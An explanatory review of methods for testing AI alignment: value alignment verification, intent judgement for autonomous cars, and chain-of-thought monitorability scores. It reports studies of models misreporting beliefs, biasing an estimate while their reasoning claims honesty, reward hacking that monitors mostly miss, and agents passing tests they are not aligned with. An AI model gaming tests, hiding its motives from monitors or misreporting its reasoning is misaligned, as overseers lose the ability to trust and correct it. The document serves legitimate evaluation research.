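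*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* combines the two errors in one number, the normalised Hamming distance, which is the share of yes-or-no answers that are wrong. For two arms on mobile bases, this distance fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight. The measure has the same weakness as accuracy when constraints are rare. In the example with 81 cells, the algorithm that found four of the five real constraints also invented four, so it made five errors in total. An algorithm that selected nothing would also make five errors, so both would score 0.06.

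Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* by dividing the area that was both predicted to be unsafe and truly unsafe by the area that was either. In the 81-cell example, this overlap is 4 / 9, or 0.44, for the first algorithm and 0 for the one that selects nothing.

One method makes small changes to an expert's actions in a learned simulation. If a changed route earns more reward than the expert's, the method treats this as a sign that the route breaks a constraint, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. In four mazes, the predicted and true forbidden areas had an average overlap of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method. However, the test marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe for every method, so the overlap measures how well each method located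 the forbidden area, but not whether it would have made the area too large.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much time robots spent in forbidden areas when they planned with the inferred constraints. Depending on the maze, robots spent 4% to 9% of their time there with the new method's constraints, compared with 14% to 21% with the earlier method's. Even robots that planned with the true constraints spent up to 6% of their time there, because they clipped corners while following their planned routes.

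## Testing whether an agent shares a person's values

A hospital choosing a delivery robot needs to know whether the robot's choices would be acceptable, but it doesn't need a list of every constraint the robot respects. It can ask the robot questions instead of waiting to see what happens. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a short test for this purpose, which they compare to a driving test. The tester writes it once, from one person's values, and can then give it to any agent.

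### What it means to pass

"Values" here means a reward function, which gives each state a score. The tester judges an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, by the total reward it would collect under the person's reward function. Let V*(s) be the highest total that any policy could expect when starting from state s, and V^π(s) the total that the agent's policy π would expect. The agent is aligned within a tolerance ε (epsilon) if

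V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Suppose the person deducts 1 point for each unit of ordinary corridor and 50 for each unit of forbidden corridor. The direct route to the supply room has 6 ordinary units and 4 forbidden ones, so it loses 206 points. The loop loses 12 and the basement route loses 15. If ε is 5, a robot that takes the basement route is aligned, because it loses only 3 points more than it would on the loop. A robot that takes the direct route loses 194 more than it would on the loop and is misaligned. The condition applies to every starting point, including places the robot rarely reaches.

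Brown and colleagues then look for the smallest set of questions T that meets two conditions for every policy π under consideration:

- If π is misaligned, P(π passes T) ≤ δ_FPR.
- If π is aligned, P(π fails T) ≤ δ_FNR.

The tester chooses the maximum false positive rate, δ_FPR, and the maximum false negative rate, δ_FNR. A positive result means the agent passes the test and is judged to be aligned. A false positive is a misaligned agent that passes, which is the dangerous error. A false negative is an aligned agent that fails, so the hospital loses a good robot.

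This reverses the usual reading of a low false negative rate. When "dangerous" was the positive class, a low FNR meant that few dangers slipped through. Here it means only that the test turns away few good agents, and a test that passed everybody would have an FNR of 0. Suppose 50 aligned and 50 misaligned robots take a test, and all the aligned ones pass along with 10 of the others. The same results give opposite rates under the two labels:

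| Positive class | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| "Aligned" | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Misaligned" | 0.20 | 0 |

### Reward functions that guarantee aligned behaviour

The strongest tests assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best under its own reward function, which need not match the person's. Suppose the robot also deducts 1 point for each ordinary unit, but *p* points for each forbidden one. It takes the loop whenever 6 + 4*p* is more than 12. This is true for any *p* above 1.5, so on this map a robot with a *p* of 2 behaves exactly like one with a *p* of 50.

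Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set as all the reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the person too. The second "all" matters because a reward function can have more than one optimal policy. If *p* is exactly 1.5, for example, the loop and the direct route tie, and the robot might take either. A robot that scored everything at zero would be indifferent between delivering bandages and raiding the drug store, so its reward function would allow good behaviour but not guarantee it.

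To check membership of the set, Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as units of ordinary and forbidden corridor. For each state, they take an action *a* that is best for the person and an action *b* that is not. Let Φ_a and Φ_b be the feature totals that would follow from each action if the agent then did what the person wanted. An agent with weights *w* is certain to be exactly aligned (ε = 0) if

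*w* · (Φ_a − Φ_b) > 0

for every such pair. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and removing them shortens the test. The condition is slightly too strict. If the person likes two routes equally, a robot that always takes one of them is aligned, but it fails if it ranks the other below a bad route. That is a false negative, so it does no harm beyond the loss of a good robot.

If the agent can report its reward weights, the tester can check the inequalities after one question. If it can report only the reward of individual states, the tester must first solve for the weights, which takes at most as many answers as there are features.

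An agent that can only compare trajectories (whole routes) needs a different test. Each comparison gives one inequality. In one of the paper's grids, an agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each ordinary cell and loses 50 for water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational agent that uses the same features. The first checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary cells, and the second checks that it prefers crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

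### Why questions about actions are not enough

Often the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given state. Suppose a robot takes the forbidden corridor on a random 10% of its trips. If the tester asks the robot 20 times which way it would turn at the junction, the chance that it gives the right answer every time is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Asking 100 times lowers this to about 0.003%, but no finite number of questions brings it to zero. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who knows nothing else about how the policy works can never verify exact alignment from a finite number of observed actions.

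The limit on the FPR is even harder to meet than this example suggests, because it applies to every policy. With a tolerance of zero, a robot that takes one wrong turn in a million counts as misaligned, but it would almost certainly pass the test. So no finite number of action questions could guarantee an FPR below 5%, or even below 90%.

A positive tolerance makes a limit of 5% achievable in simple cases. The direct route scores 194 points less than the loop, so with ε at 5, the robot is misaligned only if it takes the direct route on more than 5/194 of its trips, or about 2.6%. If the robot can go wrong only at the junction, and its answers are independent, any misaligned robot has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 115 questions there.

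An agent's errors can also be scattered across many states. Suppose a robot always acts the same way in a given state, and its action is wrong in 1% of states. A check of one randomly chosen state has a 99% chance of missing the problem, so the robot has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing 100 independent checks. In general, an agent that is wrong in a share *q* of states passes *n* such checks with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*.

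| Share of states with a wrong action | Chance of passing 100 checks | Checks needed to push that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The 5% is a false positive rate, so the share of passing robots that are misaligned also depends on the base rate of misalignment. If 100 aligned robots and 900 robots with a 1% error rate were each given 299 checks, all the aligned robots and about 45 of the others would pass. Nearly a third of the robots that passed would be misaligned.

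### Choosing the questions

Random checks are wasteful if the tester knows where mistakes would matter. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of picking the states to ask about:

- The critical-states method picks states where the best action is better than the average action by more than a chosen threshold.
- ARP-bb picks the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities. (ARP stands for "aligned reward polytope", the region that the inequalities enclose, and "bb" for "black box".)
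- SCOT (set cover optimal teaching) picks the routes that would best teach the person's reward function to a learner, and asks for the agent's action at every step.

An exactly aligned agent always picks a best action, so it passes all of these tests. The robot that takes the basement route would fail them, even though it is within the tolerance of 5, so the tests have a false negative rate of zero only for exact alignment.

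Brown and colleagues tried the tests on random grids of various sizes. They sampled random reward functions to produce misaligned agents, so the "accuracy" they plot for these agents is 1 minus the FPR.

| Test | What the tester asks for | Misaligned agents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | The weights, in one question | None |
| Trajectory preferences | The better of two routes | None |
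| SCOT | Actions along whole routes | A few |
| ARP-bb | Actions in a small number of states | More than with SCOT |
| Critical states | Actions where the choice matters most | Depended on the threshold; many if it was high |

All three action tests therefore let some misaligned agents through. ARP-bb needed fewer questions than SCOT but let more of them through. A right answer to an action question shows that the action suits what the agent would do next, which may not be what the person would want. The critical-states test also needed more questions on larger grids, even when the reward function was no more complicated, because it asked about many states that were important for the same reason.

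### Tests built from human preferences

In the grid experiments, the tester could write down the person's reward function. Few people could do this for driving, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories in a driving simulator. A program estimates a reward function from these choices, then drops duplicate and redundant questions, and those whose two trajectories differ by less than ε in estimated reward. An agent passes if it agrees with the person on every remaining question.

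With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate. One of them had only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated person had answered. Using more than 50 answers to build the tests improved them little.

The six-question result is encouraging, but it is the best of many results. Brown and colleagues tried 51 values of ε and four numbers of answers, and repeated the experiment ten times. They also used a test as the ground truth, counting an agent as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the relevant questions from a list of more than 1,000. A perfect score therefore means that six questions sorted the sampled agents the same way as the long list did. It doesn't show that every agent that passes would be within ε of the best policy in every state.

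The tolerance ε works like a threshold. Raising it removes questions, so more agents pass. Some questions can also be too strict. If a person compared two bad trajectories, such as hitting a barrier and hitting another car, an agent that would never do either can fail for ranking them differently from the person.

In a pilot study, the researchers supplied their own preferences, and the best test was 72% accurate. About half of the agents were aligned, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate. With equal numbers of aligned and misaligned agents, 72% accuracy means that the FPR and FNR add up to 0.56. Both could be 0.28, or the test could have passed every aligned agent and 56% of the misaligned ones.

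The ground-truth labels were also weak. The researchers looked at one optimal trajectory for each reward function and labelled the function aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores states that a reasonable driver would rarely reach. For example, a car that drove well in normal traffic but dangerously after a skid could have counted as aligned.

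### Every agent or the average agent

The definition limits the error for every policy considered, whereas the experiments report the share of sampled agents that the test misjudged. These can be very different. Suppose 49 out of 50 misaligned robots always fail a test and one always passes. The average FPR is 2%, but the worst-case FPR is 100%. If agents give fixed answers to a fixed list of questions, each one either always passes or always fails, so a single false positive raises the worst-case FPR to 100% and exceeds any lower limit.

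Even if all 50 misaligned robots failed the test, the average FPR among robots of the same kind could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The hospital's suppliers may also not resemble a random sample. For example, a company that trained its robots until they passed a known test would be selecting for the policies that the test misjudges most often.

Other measures of alignment are averages by design. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a score from −1 to 1 for how well a reward function matches a person's choices between trajectories. If there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. A reward function that agrees with the person on 99 of 100 pairs scores 0.98, whether they disagree about which parking space to use or about whether to steal from a drug store.

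Some methods still give a guarantee, but only for one agent at a time. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot calculates, with high confidence, an upper limit on how much its policy could lose under the person's unknown reward function, and stops asking for demonstrations once that limit is low enough. In *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an algorithm collects samples until it can decide, with a chosen probability of being right, whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold.

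### Passing on one map

As with a learned penalty, a robot that behaves well on one map may not do so on another. If building work lengthens the loop to 20 units, the robot with a *p* of 2 takes the forbidden corridor because it loses only 14 points there, although the person would still prefer the loop.

More questions about the original map might not help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible, some of which another environment would rule out. Its method picks a few environments that together narrow the possibilities as far as the whole training set can. In simple grids, the reward functions it taught led to no loss on maps the learner had not seen. In grids with lava, the average loss was close to zero, though the loss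 on a single map could still have been serious.

Brown and colleagues had already shown that, in theory, two specially built environments are enough to test whether an agent shares a person's values. Suppose the person's rewards are rescaled so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1, and one state scores 0.60. In the first environment, the agent can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. An aligned agent should stay. In the second, the chance of the best state rises to 65%, and an aligned agent should gamble. An agent that does both must score the state between 0.55 and 0.65, which is within 0.05 of the person's score. If every state's score is that close, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, the agent is guaranteed to be aligned with an ε of 1 on any map with the same states and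 rewards.

But each of these two "queries" requires the agent's choice in every state, so the number of individual answers still grows with the number of states. The tester must also be able to build any environment, including ones with gambles that no real hospital could offer.

### When stated preferences don't predict actions

If an agent is rational, a tester can draw conclusions about situations that the test left out. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that many tests of self-driving cars implicitly depend on rationality. For example, if a car follows another at a safe distance, testers may assume that it will still do so with irrelevant traffic in other lanes. In simulations, AI drivers were not consistently rational in this sense.

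Language models have similar problems. *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) found widespread irrationality in models up to GPT-5.5, and concluded that aligning a model's values can reduce it but not eliminate it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes robots that produce a sensible plan and then act against it. Such a robot could answer every preference question correctly and still enter the drug store.

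Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested a weaker assumption than strict rationality. Their "near-rational" agent may choose with some randomness and have any preferences, but its actions must fit its stated beliefs. They gave medical cases to four versions of language models, asked for the probability of a disease, and separately asked for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the disease, the diagnosis should add no information about whether the patient has it.

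The model's decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. On average, knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the disease by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, so the mismatch was small for the stronger model. These tests measure beliefs rather than values, but a preference test depends on the same link between answers and actions. Yamin and colleagues add that even a model that passed could be deliberately misreporting its beliefs. The same applies to the hospital's test, since a robot with a *p* of 0 could report 50 if that helped it get into the building.

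The person may not be rational either, which matters when a program estimates their reward function from their choices. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward without seeing a much larger one further away. A program that assumes the person is nearly rational would infer that the two rewards are worth about the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the assumed link between rewards and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. A test that relies on this function could then fail aligned agents and pass misaligned ones.

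Using a language model in place of the person may not solve this. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. The answers were too inconsistent for any single set of values to reproduce them.

### When the agent and the person use different features

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the robot share the same features. Suppose a robot deducts 50 points for each forbidden unit, as the person does, but adds 300 for entering the forbidden corridor when no guard is nearby. If the test has no feature for guards, and a guard is present in every question, the robot passes. On a night with no guard, the robot enters the corridor because the direct route earns it 300 − 206 = 94 points.

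They argue that the assumption may still be reasonable. Features can be very complex and can come from a neural network, and some robots can detect when their features don't explain what a person does and ask for help. They also suggest that approximate features may be good enough, and cite the pilot study as tentative evidence. This evidence is weak, because 72% accuracy doesn't show how much of the error came from mismatched features.

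Some researchers call this problem *concept alignment*. In a grid example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a person overlooks notches that would open a way to the better of two goals and walks to the other one. An observer who assumes the person knows about the notches wrongly infers that the chosen goal is worth more. The proposed remedy is to infer the person's view of the map and the reward function together.

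*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) measures how bad a policy that looks optimal to a learner could be for a teacher who uses different features. If this "teaching risk" is small, a learner that matches the teacher's demonstrations is guaranteed a nearly optimal policy. Other work compares goals instead of reward functions. *Goal Alignment* (2023) lets the person and the robot disagree about how the world works, and *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) extends the approach to language models. Both assume that the person and the agent describe the world with the same set of basic facts, although the 2023 paper says this assumption is easy to relax.

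In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) relax both of Brown and colleagues' assumptions. Their method allows for noisy choices and takes its features from a language model's internal representation of text instead of a handwritten list. They compared text from a model trained to be less toxic with text from the original model to infer what the training had rewarded. The method produces a range of plausible reward functions, which narrowed over five rounds of data.

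They also trained the original model on the inferred reward. When that reward was inferred from one round of data, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. With the reward inferred from later rounds, it became less toxic and stayed fluent. The early reward function fit the evidence available at the time but still led to bad behaviour, much like a misaligned agent that passes a short test. The method has no pass mark and no limit on the FPR. To reach a verdict, an auditor would need to choose a threshold and measure how often models already known to be misaligned passed it.

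## Judging intent when no one can observe the true motive

A car drives towards a crosswalk on a slippery road, and a parked truck blocks its view. A pedestrian steps out, and the car hits them. Investigators have a copy of the car's driving policy, but a program learned that policy by trial and error, so it contains no statement of the car's goal. They have to judge from the policy's choices whether the car was trying to hit the pedestrian.

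In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) simulated this accident and proposed judging it by comparing the agent's policy with the policies most and least likely to hit the pedestrian. "Intentional" is the positive class, so a false positive would label an accident as deliberate.

### Intention quotient and scope of agency

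The method needs a complete model of the situation, including how the brakes respond on ice and how the pedestrian is likely to move. A program uses this model to calculate, from any point in the drive, three probabilities of a collision: P for the car's own policy, P_max for the policy most likely to cause one and P_min for the policy least likely to. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing a driver with a car that never moves would be unfair.

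The scope of agency is how much the car's choices could change the chance of a collision:

Scope of agency = P_max − P_min.

The intention quotient is how close the policy came to maximising that chance:

Intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Suppose that P_max is 0.60, P_min is 0.10 and P is 0.50. The scope of agency is 0.50 and the quotient is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. A second later the car is skidding, P_max is 0.95, and P_min and P are both 0.90. The quotient is now 0, but the scope of agency is only 0.05, so the car's choice has little effect on P.

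For a whole drive, the method averages the agency across moments without weighting, then averages the quotients weighted by agency. In this example, the two moments together have an agency of 0.28 and a quotient of (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.55, or 0.73.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues used these thresholds:

| Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | At least 0.75 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
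| At least 0.5 | At most 0.25 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |
| At least 0.5 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Abstain |
| Below 0.5 | Any | Abstain |

The simulated accident had a quotient of 0.73, just short of the threshold. Its agency was only 0.18, which means that the most careful driver would have been, on average, 18 percentage points less likely to hit the pedestrian than the most dangerous one. With agency that low, the method would have abstained even if the quotient had been 1.

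Where the recording starts also matters. Adding a stretch of road where nothing the car does affects the outcome leaves the quotient unchanged but lowers the average agency, which can turn a verdict into an abstention.

### Testing the policy in other situations

When the evidence is too weak, the method generates similar situations and calculates what the same policy would have done in them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. They added five situations at a time until the averages supported a verdict.

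| Situations analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the accident itself) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 situations, the method found evidence of intentional behaviour. In the new situations, the car had more control over the outcome and still drove much like a car trying to hit the pedestrian.

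The researchers then compared this policy with two others in the same accident.

| Policy | Situations analysed | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Abstain |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The second policy reached the limit of 100 situations without a verdict. Its agency was the highest of the three, so a lack of agency doesn't explain this. Its quotient appeared to settle at about 0.53, so more situations would probably have confirmed that it lay between the two thresholds. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.5 would have made the verdict "intentional" without any new evidence.

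A high quotient also does not show whether an outcome was an aim or a side effect. Suppose a car in a hurry always accelerates, and accelerating is the surest way to hit the pedestrian. Its quotient is 1, although it would have driven the same way on an empty road. Under the test by Ward and colleagues, it did not intend the collision, because it would have accelerated even if the collision were guaranteed anyway. A situation where the car has to brake to hit the pedestrian would be more revealing, because a car that was only in a hurry would still accelerate.

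Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the agent's beliefs, which is partly why they claim only incomplete evidence of intent. A car whose sensors mistook the pedestrian for a shadow might also get a high quotient. This matters because Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes using these measures to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes harm.

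The study does not report a true or false positive rate, and could not have, because nobody knew the three policies' true intentions. A tester could measure these rates by training some policies to hit pedestrians and others only to reach a destination, then counting how often the method tells them apart.

### Abstentions and error rates

Suppose a tester does this with 100 policies of each kind, and an observer has to judge all of them. The tester then lets the same observer abstain on the 60 policies closest to its threshold.

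| | Must answer | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional: right / wrong / abstained | 80 / 20 / 0 | 66 / 4 / 30 |
| Accidental: right / wrong / abstained | 80 / 20 / 0 | 66 / 4 / 30 |
| TPR among decided cases | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| FPR among decided cases | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Share of cases decided | 100% | 70% |
| Share of all intentional policies caught | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Leaving out the cases where the observer abstains can make both rates look much better, even though the observer is no better at telling the policies apart and catches fewer of the intentional ones. An observer that answered only the easiest case of each kind could have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. The rates therefore need to be reported with the share of cases decided, preferably for each class, since an observer might abstain mostly on the dangerous cases.

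*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for a different kind of judgement. In the paper, a simulated robot maintains equipment on the Moon and, after each action, uses its sensors to judge whether the action had the intended effects. It can answer "verified", "refuted" or "unverified", where "unverified" is an abstention.

| Action | Judgements decided | Decided judgements that were wrong |
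|---|---|---|
| Docking at equipment | 98.9% | 0.29% |
| Picking up an object | 67.5% | 0% |
| Handing over cargo | 77.3% | 0.74% |
| Removing a module from a live unit | 41.3% | 0% |
| All actions | 96.2% | 0.26% |

The overall figure of 96.2% mostly reflects docking, which accounted for 37,990 of the 51,654 judgements. For all other actions, the share decided was about 89%. It was lowest for removing a module from a live unit, which permanently damages the connector. The 0% error rate for that action is based on only 14 removals.

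The effect of an abstention depends on what the system does next. Huang and colleagues' robot may take an irreversible action only when it has verified every required condition, and it takes another measurement if any condition is still undecided. With error-free observations, it took no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials. When the robot was instead allowed to act unless it knew that a condition was false, it took hazardous actions in 2,033 trials. In 616 of those, it had abstained on the crucial condition before acting.

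### A cue that may have changed an answer

Language models pose a similar problem. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave models 150 medical questions with five options each. They then added a cue favouring a wrong option, such as a statement that most of the user's colleagues thought it was correct. The three models they started with chose the wrong option 21 to 37 percentage points more often when given the cues.

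A second language model, called the monitor, read the first model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitor judged whether the cue had influenced the answer, with "influenced" as the positive class. But a model that picks the suggested option might have picked it without the cue, so no single answer comes with a true label.

Guan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Monitoring Monitorability* by comparing many runs with and without the cue. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer in 20 of 100 runs without the cue and in 60 of 100 runs with it. At most 20 of those 60 answers would have occurred anyway, so the cue caused at least 40 of them. As a share of the 60, that is

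R = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.67.

Nobody can say which 40 they were. Guan and colleagues reasoned that a useful monitor should flag at least this share of the suggested answers, and they scored monitors by how close they came:

Minimal-criterion TPR = min(1, share of suggested answers flagged / R).

If the monitor flags 30 of the 60 answers, this gives 0.50 / 0.67, or 0.75.

Despite its name, this figure is not a minimum for the monitor's real TPR. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that it is an upper limit on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor detects. It credits the monitor with 30 of the 40 caused answers, which assumes that none of its flags fell on the other 20. In the worst case, 20 of the flags fell on answers that the model would have given anyway, and only 10 fell on answers that the cue caused. The lower limit is therefore 10 / 40,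 or 0.25. In general, it is

Lower limit = max(0, (share of suggested answers flagged + R − 1) / R).

The monitor's real detection rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and more runs would not narrow this range. Guan and colleagues derived equivalent limits in a research note in October 2026.

The range depends on how often the model gives the suggested answer without the cue. If it never does, the cue caused all 60 answers, and both limits are 0.50. If it gives that answer in 30% of runs without the cue, R is 0.50 and the limits are 0 and 1, so the same 30 flags do not narrow the possible detection rate.

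The minimal-criterion TPR can therefore rise from 0.75 to 1 because the cue has less effect, even though the monitor flags the same share of answers. Fu and colleagues found that scores based on the two limits can move in opposite directions in practice. After they trained a small model to explain the role of cues in its reasoning, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points on one task, while one based on the lower limit fell by 6.

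### The g-mean squared score

A monitor that flagged every answer would have a perfect TPR, so Guan and colleagues combine the TPR with two true negative rates. A true negative rate (TNR) is the share of real negatives that the monitor leaves unflagged, or 1 minus the FPR. One is for runs without the cue, and the other is for runs where the model saw the cue but gave a different answer. The combined score is

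g-mean squared = minimal-criterion TPR × √(TNR without cue × TNR with cue).

Suppose the monitor flags 5 of the 100 runs without the cue, and 8 of the 40 runs where the model saw the cue but gave another answer. The true negative rates are 0.95 and 0.80, so the score is 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.80), or 0.65. Replacing the minimal-criterion TPR of 0.75 with the lower limit would reduce the score to 0.22.

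*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores monitors by multiplying the true positive rate (TPR) by the true negative rate (TNR), which is the square of their geometric mean. Monitors that always or never raise an alarm score 0. However, a monitor with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.5 gets the same score as one with these figures reversed, although the second misses five times as many real cases.

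Random guessing also scores higher than a reader might expect. A monitor that flagged half of everything at random would have TNRs of 0.50 and, in the example, a minimal-criterion TPR of 0.75, for a score of 0.38. If the model gave the suggested answer in 30% of runs without the cue, this monitor would score 0.50. With the simpler formula, it would always score 0.25.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) calculated the score for cues that appeared only as incidental details. They tested seven models on four kinds of task and told the monitor which cue to look for.

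| Task | Example of a cue | g-mean squared |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | A remark that one airline has faced criticism over its labour practices | 0.16 |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | The poet is vegan | 0.49 |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | The correct answers in the worked examples are all in the same position | 0.18 |
| Choosing a software library | A colleague's preference | 0.81 |

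For comparison, they cite overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 from Guan and colleagues' tests.

The scores of 0.16 and 0.18 are lower than a coin toss would get, whatever the strength of the cue, but the monitor's alarms can still be informative. In the first task, it detected the cue in only 16% of the cases where the model had changed its choice. A monitor with a TPR of 0.16 and no false alarms would score 0.16, even though all its alarms would be correct. The low score shows that the monitor missed most of the influence, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the cue had no effect.

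Evaluators also drop questions on which the cue has no clear effect, which can hide hard cases, as abstention can. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used 60% of the runs on each question to check that the cue made the suggested answer more common. They calculated the score from the remaining runs so that the same chance fluctuations would not affect both steps. One of their models had no eligible questions for one cue, so it received no score.

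The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule. It collects 30 responses with the cue and 30 without, and keeps a question only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance. Even if all 60 responses went into this test, a cue that raised an answer's frequency from 20% to 40% would fail. The rule removes noise but also removes weaker influences, which may be harder to detect. The share of questions kept therefore matters as much here as the share of cases decided does for an observer that abstains.

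### Reading the reasoning or only the response

Most users read a model's final response but not its reasoning. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that responses often disclose less about what influenced an answer than the reasoning does. In one test, a user asked a model to choose at random between two leisure activities. Several models tended to choose activities they had rated highly in a separate conversation. Their responses mostly presented the choice as random, even when a summary of the reasoning indicated that the model had deliberately picked its favourite. A monitor that read only the responses would have missed those cases.

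But a model's reasoning does not always reliably reveal its motive. In another test, a user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million and to a bad cause if it was higher. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down several times, ending at 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest and unaffected by the bet.

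Someone who saw only the final figure would have no reason to suspect a bias, and even someone who read the reasoning and saw the series of downward revisions might believe the claim of honesty. Betley and colleagues established the bias by comparing many estimates from pairs of prompts that were identical except for which side of the threshold helped the good cause. A single run could not have shown the bias, because a model can revise an estimate several times for good reasons.

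Even when the reasoning mentions the cue, a monitor has to decide what role it played. Lewis-Lim et al. trained models to reason more briefly and looked at the runs where the models gave the suggested wrong answer. Sometimes the reasoning made a medical argument and mentioned the cue, which was colleagues' opinion, only as agreeing with it. For one small model, the share of such cases rose from 11% before training to 37% with the tightest length limit, and its g-mean squared fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Counting any mention of the cue as influence would probably have raised the monitor's TPR, but also caused more false alarms on runs where the model considered the cue and rejected it.

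A monitorability score applies to a particular monitor and the text it was given. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between "CoT-only", "action-only" and "all-messages" monitors for this reason. Even the reasoning text can be either complete or summarised. Duzan and Cooper Stickland had the full text for some models but only a summary for the Claude models.

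### A separate score for reward intent

Researchers can get firmer labels by giving a model its motive themselves. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point. They rewarded one for doing the task as stated and the other for something else:

- exceeding a word limit instead of keeping to it
- favouring responses by Google's Gemini models over equally good ones by Anthropic's Claude models
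- writing code that passes some of the tests but not all of them

The monitor read the stated task and the model's reasoning, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different aim. Yan and Hewitt gave its answers two scores. The intervention score is Guan and colleagues' g-mean squared, with the wrong reward in place of the cue and cheating in place of the suggested answer. The reward-intent score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, and it counts every run of the wrongly rewarded model as a positive, even runs where the model didn't cheat.

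Suppose the wrongly rewarded model cheats in 60 of 100 runs, and the monitor flags all 100 but none of the other model's runs. The reward-intent score is 1, because the monitor perfectly identified which model had the wrong reward. The intervention score is 0, because the flags on the 40 honest runs count as false alarms. In those 40 runs, the model may have had the wrong aim without committing the wrong act, like the robot that finds the drug store locked.

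The table averages the results over three pairs of models for each task.

| Task | Cheating rate, right reward | Cheating rate, wrong reward | Intervention score | Reward-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Comparing responses | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Both scores were low mainly because of misses. The monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which a wrongly rewarded model cheated. In the word-limit task, the models' reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but their responses could be three times too long. A program that counted the words would have caught every violation, so in this task the response was better evidence of what the model had done than the reasoning was.

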